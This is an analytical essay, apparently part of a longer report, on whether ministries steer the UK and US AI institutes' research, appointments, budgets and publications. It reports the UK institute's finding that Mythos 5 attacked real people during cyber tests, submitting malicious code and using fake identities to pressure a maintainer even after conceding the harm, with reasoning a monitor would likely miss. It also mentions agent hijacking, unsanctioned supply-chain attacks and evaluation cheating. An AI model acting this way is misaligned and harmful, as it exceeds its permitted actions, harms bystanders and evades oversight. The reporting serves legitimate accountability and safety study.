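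The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 came out even sooner, a week after the model. UK AISI and CAISI had the model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. It also completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, something only four publicly released closed models had done in earlier tests. The opening summary gives the average, while the complete attack appears only further down. But it is hard to say which ministry would have wanted this placement. A Chinese model that can break into a company's network undermines the claim that American AI dominates and supports the claim that foreign AI is dangerous, so the finding should be coded as mixed.

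### Criticisms and the best defence

Tom's Hardware noted that CAISI had to build its own censorship test for its 2025 evaluation because no standard one existed. Outsiders can't repeat a private test, and its questions partly determine how censored a model appears. Tom's Hardware also pointed out that the evaluation left out DeepSeek V3.2, released the same week, but this criticism is weak because no careful evaluation can include a model that is a few days old.

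Another problem, at least in the GLM-5.2 report, is that CAISI compared the models' security under different conditions. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, but reached the American ones through commercial services with the companies' extra filters switched on. CAISI acknowledged that the Chinese companies' own services might have given different results. The comparison is useful to a business choosing between a downloaded Chinese model and an American subscription. It doesn't show which company trained its model more carefully, because the American models' results partly reflect the filters.

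The best defence of CAISI's choice of subjects is that the White House openly ordered it. According to NIST, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. CAISI also has good practical reasons to test these models, since American businesses can freely download them and CAISI can test them without any company's agreement.

British results give CAISI's findings some outside support. In a July 2026 study listed among its posts, the UK institute (UK AISI) estimated that the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro matched those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. CAISI had found GLM-5.2's hacking abilities comparable to those of Opus 4.6, which came out four months before GLM-5.2. The two institutes work together and share testing software, so their agreement is not fully independent, but they answer to different governments.

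The evidence therefore makes it less likely that Commerce alters or removes awkward findings in these reports, but barely changes the probability that it steers the institute towards Chinese models. Suppose the result about V4 Pro's cost had a 30% chance of appearing if Commerce alters or removes such findings and an 80% chance if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is about 0.4, which lowers a 20% probability of interference to 9%. The reports all concern Chinese models, but the Action Plan would have produced that pattern without Commerce. If the pattern had a 95% chance of appearing with steering and an 85% chance without it, the ratio is 1.1, which raises a 20% probability of steering to about 22%.

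### The missing American counterpart

CAISI has published nothing comparable about an American model since Lutnick renamed it, and the reported pause of June 2026 can't explain the lack of such reports in the year before. The last ones covered joint tests with the UK institute of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. Since then, CAISI's reports have included American models mainly for comparison with Chinese models, which performed worse.

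CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* is a partial exception. It describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against every model. CAISI added that the models "differed sharply" in how often attacks succeeded, but its post doesn't say which did well or badly, which a buyer would need to know. The only models whose weaknesses CAISI describes by name are DeepSeek's, from the earlier evaluation.

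This difference in treatment suits a ministry that promotes American products. It would also suit the AI companies that took part in the research, which might have declined if they had expected a public ranking. To separate the two explanations, an investigator could ask CAISI for the agreement governing the contest, or check whether the full paper names the models.

### The British test that attacked real people

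The UK institute's most awkward publications of 2026 are about an accident in its own tests. In late July, it was testing the hacking skills of seven models on simulated computer networks, and the models had access to the real internet. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in ten of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

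In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. The institute discovered the problem on 28 July and published its account on 4 August. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* called the accompanying 35-page technical report "admirably thorough".

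The institute openly admitted that it had left internet access open without reconsidering the risk as models improved, and that it had no monitoring designed to catch this behaviour as it happened. It also disclosed that in some runs a faulty prompt had caused the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. The institute searched about 40,000 old test transcripts for other cases it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

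On 23 October it published a much more detailed investigation of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. One possible excuse was that the model thought the maintainer was a fictional character in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by returning to the point just before the attack and editing the model's summary of its work so far to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The researchers then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer.

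After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. It still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples. Five of the six other models compared also often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would cause harm. Mythos 5 gave the most invalid reasons for believing the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it inferred that he was an AI agent from a file that only showed he might use AI coding tools.

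These findings were unwelcome for several reasons. A government body's test had targeted members of the public, and the products at fault came from two companies that had signed partnership agreements with the government the year before. Järviniemi and colleagues also repeated Anthropic's finding, about a separate incident of its own, that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's false reasoning justified its actions. Neither the August nor the October post includes a comment from a minister.

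But publishing the first report was not entirely a free choice. GitHub (the website that hosts the project), the maintainer, Anthropic and OpenAI all knew about the attack, so trying to hide it would probably have failed and caused a worse scandal. The incident also strengthens the case for a well-funded security institute. The August report came out during the handover from DSIT to the Cabinet Office, so it is weak evidence about either ministry.

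The October investigation is better evidence of independence, because the institute could have stopped after August, having published much less detail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out the same day. The two organisations had shared their findings as they worked, which could have given Anthropic a chance to soften the institute's report. If Anthropic tried, the central findings were still published.

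Suppose the August report had an 80% chance of appearing if the parent suppresses awkward findings and a 95% chance if it doesn't. Suppose also that, once the August report had appeared, the October investigation had a 60% chance of appearing with suppression and an 80% chance without it. The combined likelihood ratio is about 0.63, which lowers a 20% chance of suppression to 14%.

### Other findings about partner companies

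The UK institute has repeatedly published bad news about companies that work with the government. On 28 September 2026 it posted "GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations", which reported that OpenAI's new model did this more often than its predecessors. The headline named a partner's product and its fault, the opposite of what CAISI did with the 13 hijacked models. In July the UK institute reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and in February it described an automated method of defeating the best-defended AI systems.

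However, the criticism is spread unevenly across the partners. The institute announced a closer partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and one with Microsoft in May 2026. Several titles or summaries on its blog name an Anthropic or OpenAI model as the subject of a test, but none names a Google or Microsoft model. Posts that cover several models may include Google's. Anthropic and OpenAI may also give the institute more access or agree more readily to publication, in which case the most cooperative companies receive the most public criticism. An investigator could ask the institute how many tests it has completed for each company, without asking for the results.

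### Why published bad news can't rule out suppression

A published unwelcome finding proves only that the ministry doesn't suppress all of them. Suppose a ministry secretly has a 50% chance of blocking each unwelcome finding, independently of the others, and the institute produces ten. The chance that at least one is published is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%, and outsiders could easily mistake its publication for proof of the institute's independence. The published findings could also be untypical, because the ministry might allow those that outsiders already know about and block the rest.

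A better test starts with unwelcome findings that can be discovered from sources other than the institute's publications, such as an AI company's documents or outside participants, as with NIST's red-teaming exercise. The investigator then checks whether the institute published them. If it had published all of five such findings, the chance of that result would be 3% (0.5⁵) under a ministry that blocked half of them, but 24% under one that blocked a quarter. Ruling out a one-quarter blocking rate at the usual 5% level would take 11 findings, all published.

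## Reading appointments, dismissals, reporting lines and budgets

A ministry can prevent research by controlling an institute's staff and money, and counting findings, published or unpublished, can't reveal research that nobody started. Suppose a new director fills ten vacancies with specialists in biological weapons. Two years later, the institute has published excellent work on biological weapons and nothing on job losses, although no official has edited or delayed a report.

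Outsiders can usually date appointments, resignations and budgets, but showing that these changed the research is harder. An investigator has to compare each date with the institute's hiring and publications over the following year or two.

### The vulnerability index

Economists faced a similar problem with central banks. Many governments had passed laws to make their central banks independent, but the laws didn't show whether politicians respected them. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti built an index of legal independence for 72 countries. They also used several measures of actual independence, including how often governors changed. Cukierman and Webb later used a narrower measure, political vulnerability, defined as the share of political changes soon followed by a new governor.

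Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, applied both measures to 87 regulators in 17 Western European countries, in fields such as energy, medicines and financial markets:

vulnerability = changes of government followed within six months by a new head ÷ all changes of government

turnover = 1 ÷ average tenure of the heads, in years

They counted a change of government after every election, new prime minister or change in the governing parties. Across the tenures of 321 chief executives, average vulnerability was 0.09 and average turnover was 0.19, or roughly one new head every five years.

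A vulnerability of 0.09 might look like a sign of mild political pressure, but ordinary turnover would produce about the same figure. If heads leave at random at a rate of r a year, the chance of a departure in any given six months is:

1 − e^(−r ÷ 2)

With r at 0.19, the chance is 9%. On average, then, these regulators' heads were about as likely to leave just after a change of government as at any other time. But the regulators differed widely, and the most vulnerable scored 0.66. An investigator should check an agency's usual turnover first. By the same formula, if an agency gets a new head every year on average, there is a 39% chance of a departure in any six months, whatever the politicians do.

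Hanretty and Koop also asked whether legal protections make regulators more independent in practice. They scored each regulator's formal independence based on legal provisions such as a fixed term for the head and limits on dismissal, then compared this with a score for actual independence that combined vulnerability and turnover. Legal protections had a modest effect, about half that of the strength of a country's rule of law.

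Even this modest effect depends on the method used. The two scores had almost no correlation (0.03) before Hanretty and Koop adjusted for differences between countries. When they counted departures within nine or 12 months instead of six, the effect of legal protections narrowly missed statistical significance, even at the loose 10% threshold.

The index can also miss a political removal that happens slowly. Britain's Labour government took power in 1997 and three years later declined to reappoint the head of the Office of Fair Trading, the competition regulator. Hanretty and Koop quote a newspaper report that some people believed the real reason was that he had refused politically inspired demands for investigations. Because he left long after the six-month window, his case does not raise the regulator's vulnerability score.

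### Applying the index to the two institutes

The US institute has been through one change of president, in January 2025, and its director announced her departure within weeks. The UK institute has been through two changes of prime minister, but only the first, in July 2024, can count so far. Burnham's appointments date from 20 July 2026, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026), so the six months after the second change don't end until January 2027. There is no known public list of the UK institute's directors with their dates, so the table uses its chair, Ian Hogarth, who was in post before the July 2024 change and still there seven months after it.

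| | Changes of government, with six months completed | Followed by a new head | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| US institute (director) | 1 | 1 | 1 ÷ 1 = 1.00 |
| UK institute (chair) | 1 | 0 | 0 ÷ 1 = 0.00 |

The two institutes have the highest and lowest possible scores, but each score is based on one case, so neither means much. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.025 to 1 for the American score and from 0 to 0.975 for the British one. A body as vulnerable as the average European regulator would have a 9% chance of scoring 1.00 after its first change of government. Presidents change every four or eight years, so collecting enough cases would take decades.

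The European average is also an unfair standard, because Hanretty and Koop studied regulators that the law had placed outside ministers' chain of command, and both AI institutes are inside it. Neither institute has a statute of its own, and no known rule prevents the head from holding another government post. Arvind Raman currently heads both NIST and the US institute. A rule on other posts was the provision in Hanretty and Koop's measure that best distinguished the better-protected regulators from the rest.

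Turnover is slightly more informative. The first US director served about a year and Chris Fall about three months. Their average tenure was 0.625 years, so turnover was 1 ÷ 0.625 = 1.6 a year. Including the director who lasted only days in April 2026 raises it to about 2.4. The highest figure among the 87 European regulators was 0.73. The US institute's leadership has clearly been unstable, but turnover can't show whether politics, pay or bad luck was the cause.

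To find out, an investigator has to examine the circumstances of each departure. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026) did this for central banks, identifying the political drivers of 132 changes of governor in 28 economies. The US institute has had only three departures, few enough to study one by one.

### Three American directors

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, had taken the job under President Biden. She announced her departure in early February 2025, about two and a half weeks after Trump's inauguration. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) reports that the Senate confirmed Howard Lutnick as Commerce Secretary about two weeks after her announcement. Because she announced it before he took charge of the department, her departure more likely reflects the change of president than pressure from Commerce. The head of NIST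 had also left at the start of the year, for a job at a private standards body.

The second departure is more revealing, although it falls outside the vulnerability index because it came 15 months after the inauguration. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the institute, then replaced him with Fall while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, quotes a department spokesman praising Fall's "scientific leadership". A department official thanked Burns and said only that Commerce had decided to move in a different direction.

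Anthropic was in a public dispute with the administration at the time because it had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. Mitchell describes the dispute as context, but none of her sources says that it was why Burns lost the job. If it was, the objection could have come from the Pentagon or the White House as easily as from Commerce. Burns would also have been testing the products of two recent employers, which is an ordinary reason to hesitate over him. Fall was more of an insider. He had been a senior adviser to the Deputy Secretary of Commerce, according to Bennet, and had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

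Suppose such a reversal had a 10% chance of happening if Commerce uses appointments to steer the institute's work, and a 5% chance if it doesn't, because background checks and second thoughts also end appointments. Seeing a reversal would then raise a 20% chance of influence to 33%, since the likelihood ratio is 2. The Commerce Secretary has the authority to choose the director, so even a political choice would not be interference with findings. Staff might still learn from it that a connection with the wrong company is dangerous.

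Fall resigned in July. Bennet reports that, according to a Commerce official, everyone had understood from the start that his appointment was temporary. The department had not said so in April, when its spokesman announced that Fall would "serve as the next Director". The official may have been describing a private understanding, or may have been trying to make an awkward resignation look planned. Fall's appointment letter would help settle which, if it gives an end date.

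Commerce also said in July that it expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but it had not done so by early November, more than 15 weeks later. An acting head can keep an institute running, but may be reluctant to start a three-year research programme that a successor could cancel. NIST's publication rules also give its director the power to approve or refuse research, so Raman, who should argue for the institute's reports, can also stop them.

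### Staff cuts and new money

In February 2025, two news organisations reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, or about 15%. The plan was to dismiss staff on probation, which usually lasts for an employee's first year. Meyer warned that this could be fatal to the AI institute, where most staff were still on probation because the institute was so new.

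The cuts that followed were much smaller than the predicted 500. Cybersecurity Dive reported that NIST had dismissed 70 probationary workers, about 2% of its employees, and that 22 members of the House had written to Lutnick in protest. They feared further losses because the department planned to cut its total workforce by about 20%. It isn't known how many of the 70 worked on AI safety. An investigator who treated the prediction as the number of dismissals would overstate the cut about sevenfold.

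Dismissing the staff with the shortest service would hit a new institute hard, whatever it studied. Cybersecurity Dive attributes the dismissals to the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting initiative. At least 170 people also lost their jobs at the federal cybersecurity agency, which belongs to a different department. Because bodies under other departments had similar cuts at about the same time, the dismissals more likely came from the president's office than from Commerce. Lutnick had praised NIST at his confirmation hearing, calling it "an essential hub of knowledge", though nominees have good reason to speak well of the agencies they hope to run.

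An overall cut can change the balance of research. Suppose an institute has 30 testers, of whom 24 study cyberattacks and six study how chatbots affect people. If it loses five people from the smaller team, its staff falls by only 17%, but just one person is left to study chatbots' effects. Investigators should ask for staff numbers and spending by team, as well as the totals. They should also adjust budgets for inflation before comparing them, because a frozen budget buys less each year.

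In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the UK institute to test new AI systems and develop technical standards. Spread over four years, this would add £30 million a year, or 45%, to the institute's existing £66 million a year. Over two years, it would add 91%. The institute had published its detailed investigation of Mythos 5 the day before the announcement. Ministers had almost certainly settled the sum by then, though the awkward findings evidently did not make them withdraw it.

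The rest of the package included £165 million for biosecurity, £130 million for two cyber defence programmes, and £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs. A ministry promoting AI might have been expected to avoid that last subject, so its inclusion counts against the simple prediction that the government won't fund research on job losses. But if the money goes to a body other than the institute, ministers will have chosen who studies the problem, and an investigator should check whether that body can publish its results freely.

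Money can also come from companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are to give Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, while the Treasury is putting in £100 million. The lab is separate from the institute, but the institute tests models made by both companies. In the United States, OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support, according to the Associated Press story that ABC News carried. A company might offer such help because it wants a competent tester or a grateful one, so an investigator should record the help as a possible source of influence separate from the ministry.

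### Reporting to the White House

Lutnick reportedly invited two White House officials to help manage the institute: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In the October 2026 account that Reuters relayed, a senior Commerce official said the invitation came about six months earlier, which would be roughly April, the month when Commerce dropped Burns and chose Fall. The plan to put three of the institute's senior staff under the two men became public only in October.

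The Commerce official's account made the change look like Lutnick's own idea. A White House official said that problems coordinating with Commerce had shown the need to bring the institute's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI. Each account favors the speaker's side, but both could be true. Lutnick may have offered to share control in April and then lost more of it than he intended.

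The Associated Press reported in November that critics of the informal arrangement feared officials might weaken or alter findings to please the technology industry. Others thought working closer to the president could bring the institute more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, because an institute might receive a larger budget for topics the White House prefers and lose the freedom to study others.

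An informal reporting line is hard to document because the organisation chart need not change. Calendars and emails would show who attends the institute's planning meetings, who comments on drafts and who decides which model to test next. If the three officials have moved formally, an agreement may also set out who supervises them and which office pays them. These records would be more useful than another anonymous account of the mood inside the institute.

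The table sets out which office each event points to.

| Event | Who reportedly acted | Office it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly leaves, February 2025 | Kelly, before Lutnick took office | Presidency, if any |
| NIST dismisses 70 people, early 2025 | Trump's cost-cutting initiative | White House |
| Burns replaced by Fall, April 2026 | Commerce Department | Commerce, perhaps under pressure from elsewhere |
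| Invitation to manage the institute jointly, about April 2026 | Lutnick | Commerce, but it gave the White House a role |
| Fall resigns, July 2026 | Fall, for reasons not made public | Neither clearly |
| Senior staff to answer to Kratsios and Cairncross, October 2026 | White House | White House |

The evidence suggests that Commerce chose the directors, and it increasingly suggests that the White House directs the work. The reported June 2026 order to pause public reports fits this pattern, because Cairncross was one of the officials behind it.

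A likelihood ratio can compare the two offices' influence. Suppose White House officials were 30% likely to take over supervision of senior staff if the White House has more influence than Commerce, and 10% likely if Commerce has more. The ratio is 3, so someone who began with even odds would now put the chance that the White House has more influence at 75%. This comparison may be too simple, because in October Trump also made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, responsible for coordinating AI policy, which adds a third office that may have a claim on the institute's work.

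### The Alan Turing Institute

A ministry can also redirect a research body it doesn't run. The Alan Turing Institute, founded in 2015, is a charity with its own board and the backing of more than a dozen universities. But its main funder is the government, through the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of the public funding body UK Research and Innovation (UKRI).

In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to the Turing's board. He proposed shifting its focus to "national security, defence and sovereign capability", according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025). Sovereign capability means technology that Britain controls itself. Unlike the AI institute, the Turing did not have to take orders from Kyle, but its board had to consider that the government provided most of its funding.

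The Turing agreed to do more defence work. In a reply quoted in Times Higher Education's *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure*, its leaders promised to concentrate on work that was an "effective deployment of any public funds". They said they would continue research on health and the environment where it could support the government's missions and the interests of their "philanthropic and private funders". Those funders gave the Turing a reason, and some of the money, to continue research that Kyle had not asked for.

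By October 2025 the Turing had translated the new priorities into projects. It announced a mission to protect energy, transport and utilities from cyberattacks, according to Think Digital Partners' *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (2025). It also commissioned Blythe Crawford, a former Royal Air Force commander, to advise the board on how to support the government's ambitions in defence and intelligence. Environmental research continued, but the Turing now described its forecasting work as building "sovereign capability", the phrase Kyle had used. An investigator would need the earlier project plans to tell whether the research had changed or only its description.

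The Turing also closed projects. AcademicJobs' *Alan Turing Institute underperformance review* says that the institute closed or transferred about a quarter of them, affecting up to 140 staff, but AcademicJobs is a recruitment site and a weak source for such figures. The dates of the closures matter more than the total, because Kyle's letter can't explain any that the Turing had decided on before he wrote. Some may have been under way by then, since the minister who described the letter to Parliament said the Turing had already "made progress with its recent reforms" but still needed to move away from a broad range of projects. The subjects of the closed projects would show whether the cuts fell mainly outside defence and security.

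The Turing's chair, Doug Gurr, resigned on 1 April 2026, according to AcademicJobs, shortly after the Charity Commission had issued formal advice to the institute about its governance. George Williamson became chief executive later that year. *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) reports that he had previously run the government unit that builds gadgets for Britain's spy agencies. Gurr's resignation has several possible explanations, but Williamson's background closely matches what Kyle had requested.

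In April UKRI, the Turing's funder, repeated much of Kyle's request. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* calls its assessment independent and praises the Turing's scientific work. The review recommended a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core", according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory’*. It also recommended that the Turing and EPSRC agree on how to judge value for money. UKRI would help the new chief executive prepare a plan by September, and someone independent would then assess it.

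The letter and the review share a source, so the review is not fully independent evidence that the Turing needed to specialise in security. The minister had told Parliament seven months earlier that the government was working with UKRI to carry out Kyle's vision.

Weak governance is a good rival explanation for part of the change. In April 2024, under the previous government, an independent panel found that the Turing did valuable work but that its governance was a "hindrance" (*Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’*, Times Higher Education, 2024). Pressure to reform its management therefore came before Kyle. But weak governance doesn't explain why the new mission had to be defence rather than, say, medicine. The panel also called for a stronger funding settlement, and an institute that needs more money has good reason to listen to its main funder's stated preferences.

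The Turing kept to Kyle's direction after he had left and his department had closed. He left the post in September 2025, and when Burnham abolished DSIT in July 2026, science went to the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds (Times Higher Education, *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed*, 2026). In October Williamson nevertheless said "national resilience" would be the Turing's main focus, from protecting critical systems to spotting disinformation backed by foreign states. A month later, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that a review had found "positive progress".

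This is strong evidence of influence on the agenda, because Kyle stated his preference openly and the Turing, its funder and its new chief executive all adopted something close to it. It is not evidence that any minister altered or suppressed a finding. An investigator should keep watching after a minister leaves, because by then the minister's priorities may have become part of a funding plan and a new chief executive's job.

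## Comparing institutes that have different parents

Kyle put his wishes for the Turing in a letter, so anyone could compare them with what the Turing did next. When no such letter exists, the record of another country's institute can give some idea of what would have happened without the suspected influence.

### Choosing a comparison

A good comparison institute does much the same work as the one under study, tests the same models with similar access, normally publishes its results and has the same security concerns. It should differ in the suspected cause, such as the parent's mission or a change of government. This is John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which holds that if two cases with different outcomes match in every respect but one, that one probably explains the difference. The suspected cause must also not have affected the comparison institute. If American officials had persuaded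 Canada to drop a topic, for example, comparing the two countries would make the American change look like part of a worldwide trend.

The UK and US institutes are the best-matched pair. Akiko Murakami, the head of Japan's institute, grouped the two governments together in a May 2026 presentation (村上 (Murakami), *JAI-Trust*) as having built their own ability to test models. Japan's institute is much smaller. Its annual report, *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (March 2026), put its staff at about 30, compared with about 60 at the US institute and 200 at the UK one. The EU AI Office is a poor match because it is a regulator. It covers the whole European AI market, as Araujo and colleagues noted, and may keep a company's test result confidential because it is preparing a case against that company.

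With so few bodies, an investigator can ask the same questions of each and follow up particular differences, but can't produce a firm statistical estimate. The bodies differ in size, legal powers, parent and politics all at once, so there are more possible causes than cases. They also influence one another. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem: ten villages that copied a custom from the same neighbour are closer to one observation than to ten. If every pair among n bodies has a correlation of ρ, together they are worth this many independent observations:

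effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Seven bodies with a correlation of 0.5 provide as much evidence as 7 ÷ 4, or 1.75, independent bodies. Nobody knows the true correlation, but it is unlikely to be near zero. Araujo and colleagues found that the British, American and Japanese institutes were all "heavily influenced" by the process that led to Britain's AI summit in 2023.

### Seven bodies side by side

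The British, American and Japanese entries in this table rest mainly on the institutes' own documents. The naming entries for South Korea, Canada and Singapore come from Murakami, who listed only the British and American name changes. The parent given for Canada's institute comes from a copy of Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*, a weak source. "Not checked" means that the answer has to come from the body's own current pages, and does not indicate what those pages contain.

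| Body | Parent | Political change since 2023 | Name changed? | Bias or societal harm in the agenda? | Model evaluations published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | DSIT, then the Cabinet Office | New ruling party, July 2024; new prime minister, July 2026 | Yes, February 2025 | Bias excluded; other effects on society kept | Yes, of American and Chinese models |
| US | Commerce, through NIST | New ruling party, January 2025 | Yes, June 2025 and autumn 2026 | Neither is in the mission statement | Yes, but separate reports only on Chinese models |
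| Japan | Cabinet Office and 12 other government bodies; secretariat in a public IT agency | New prime ministers, October 2024 and October 2025, same party | No | Both | Yes, of American and Chinese models |
| South Korea | Not checked | New ruling party, June 2025 | None listed by May 2026 | Not checked | Not checked |
| Canada | Industry ministry | New prime minister, March 2025, same party | None listed by May 2026 | Not checked | Not checked |
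| Singapore | A centre at Nanyang Technological University | New prime minister, May 2024, same party | None listed by May 2026 | Not checked | Joint test reports in 2025; later ones not checked |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | New Commission, December 2024, same president | No; "safety" was never in the name | Not checked | Not checked |

All seven have had some change of political leadership since 2023, so none offers a comparison free of that effect. Among the national institutes, those in Japan, Canada and Singapore come closest, because these countries changed prime ministers but kept the same ruling party.

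### Did everyone move away from "safety"?

Six of the seven bodies were called AI safety institutes at the end of 2024. Three of the six (those in the UK, the US and South Korea) had just come under a new ruling party or later did, and two of those three dropped "safety" from their names. None of the other three is known to have done so. This is only weak evidence of a political effect. If the two renamings had fallen on the six bodies at random, both would have landed in the group with a new ruling party 3 times in 15, or 20% of the time. Even if South Korea had renamed its institute too, the chance would have been 1 in 20, which is the strongest result six bodies can give.

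Other members of the international network also kept the word "safety". According to Murakami, Australia founded its institute in November 2025, nine months after Britain dropped the word. Australia still chose the name AI Safety Institute, which appears in the title of a May 2026 post by Britain's AI Security Institute about the two institutes' partnership. France, which founded its "Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle" two weeks before the British renaming, is harder to classify because *sécurité* covers both safety and security. English sources translate it as "security", so a coder working from the translation would find a shift that may not exist.

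In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that "aim to advance AI safety". The members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The British government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), attributes the change to the network's "evolving priorities" and the need for measurement to keep up with the technology. Murakami dates the renaming to February 2026, but her institute's annual report says that members agreed to it at the December meeting.

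On either date, the network changed its name after Britain and the United States had renamed their institutes, so its change can't have caused theirs. The change is also weak evidence that the other members had reached the same view independently, because the two countries with the most say had already dropped the word "safety". The United States chaired the network in its first year, and Britain became its coordinator at the time of the change. They didn't simply impose their own vocabulary, however, since the new name contains neither "security" nor "innovation". "Measurement" may have been a word that all ten members could accept, including those that still called their own institutes safety institutes.

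The institutes' names are only a rough guide to their work. Japan allows a better comparison because its institute has published detailed documents throughout the period. In July 2026 it revised its guide for companies that test their own AI systems (AISI Japan, *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド (第1.20版) 概要*, 2026). The guide still includes fairness among its six main elements of AI safety and preventing misinformation among its criteria. The revision also added a check on whether an AI agent gradually accumulates information skewed towards particular groups or viewpoints. It came 17 months after Kyle excluded bias from the UK institute's work and a year after Lutnick left it off the US institute's list of tasks. The Japanese institute's guides had covered AI's effects on users, but in October 2025 it also published a study of AI's effects on society as a whole.

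Yet Japan's institute was moving towards security too. AISI Japan began a series of expert meetings on AI security in February 2025, the same month that Britain renamed its institute. In December 2025 the Japanese prime minister told ministers to strengthen the institute, aim for a staff of 200 "on a par with Britain" and take every precaution over AI security. Both model evaluations that the institute published in October 2026 measured how well models write code to attack software.

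So some of the British and American shift towards security would probably have happened without pressure from Commerce or DSIT. The removal of fairness is harder to explain as part of a general trend, because Japan gave more attention to security but kept fairness. Suppose Japan had a 20% chance of keeping fairness in its guide if the whole field was dropping the subject, and a 70% chance if the removal was particular to Britain and the United States. The ratio of 3.5 would move someone from even odds to a 78% chance that the cause was particular to those two countries. That cause could still be a president or prime minister rather than the parent department.

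There are two reasons not to put too much weight on Japan. Its guide lists what companies should check but doesn't commit the institute to testing for discrimination itself. And the prime minister's order came two months after she took office, so Japan's move towards security was partly political direction. The expert meetings are better evidence of a general trend because they started eight months before she took office.

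The obvious technical cause of such a trend is AI's growing ability to hack. Mythos Preview, the model that caused most of the alarm, may help explain Japan's two cyber evaluations, since Murakami cited it in May 2026 as a reason for more testing. But Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, so it can't explain why Britain and the United States changed their institutes' names in 2025.

### The same models after June 2026

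In June 2026 White House officials reportedly told the US institute to pause its public reports, citing security. The UK institute faced much the same danger from the same models, so its publications show what a similar body did without that instruction. Japan's institute provides a third set of publications to compare.

*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, an Anthropic study (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), dates the US institute's assessment of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, to 17 September. This confirms that the institute published three reports on Chinese models after the instruction. The Japanese dates come from *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), on the news site 日本時事新聞.

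| Model | UK institute, to 26 October | US institute, to early December | Japan's institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | July | 1 May, before the instruction | None known |
| GLM-5.2 (China) | July | 17 July | 2 October |
| Kimi K3 (China) | 23 July, with the US | 23 July, with the UK | None known |
| GLM-5.3 (China) | None | 17 September | 30 October |
| Mythos 5 (US) | 4 August and 23 October | None | None known |
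| GPT-6 Astra (US) | 28 September | None | None known |

The June instruction probably didn't create the difference in how often the two institutes publish tests of American models. In the 12 months before the instruction, the AI Security Institute published three posts on tests of named American models: one on three Claude models in November 2025, and one each on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. It published three more in the four and a half months after the instruction. The US institute published none in either period, so a difference-in-differences comparison shows no drop there that could be attributed to the instruction.

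The gap between the two institutes predates the alarm of 2026. They were still publishing joint tests of American models in December 2024, but by November 2025 only the UK institute was reporting on American models. Trump's inauguration, Lutnick's arrival and the renaming all happened between those dates. The timing therefore fits political influence much better than the alarm, though it doesn't distinguish Commerce's influence from the White House's.

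The subject of the British posts has also changed. The two from spring 2026 measured how well American models could hack, while the three since June are about models attacking people or systems without permission. No British title or summary since June announces a separate assessment of a new American model's hacking ability, so both institutes may have become more cautious about the most sensitive subject. Four and a half months is too short to be sure, since the UK institute had published only two such posts in the previous year.

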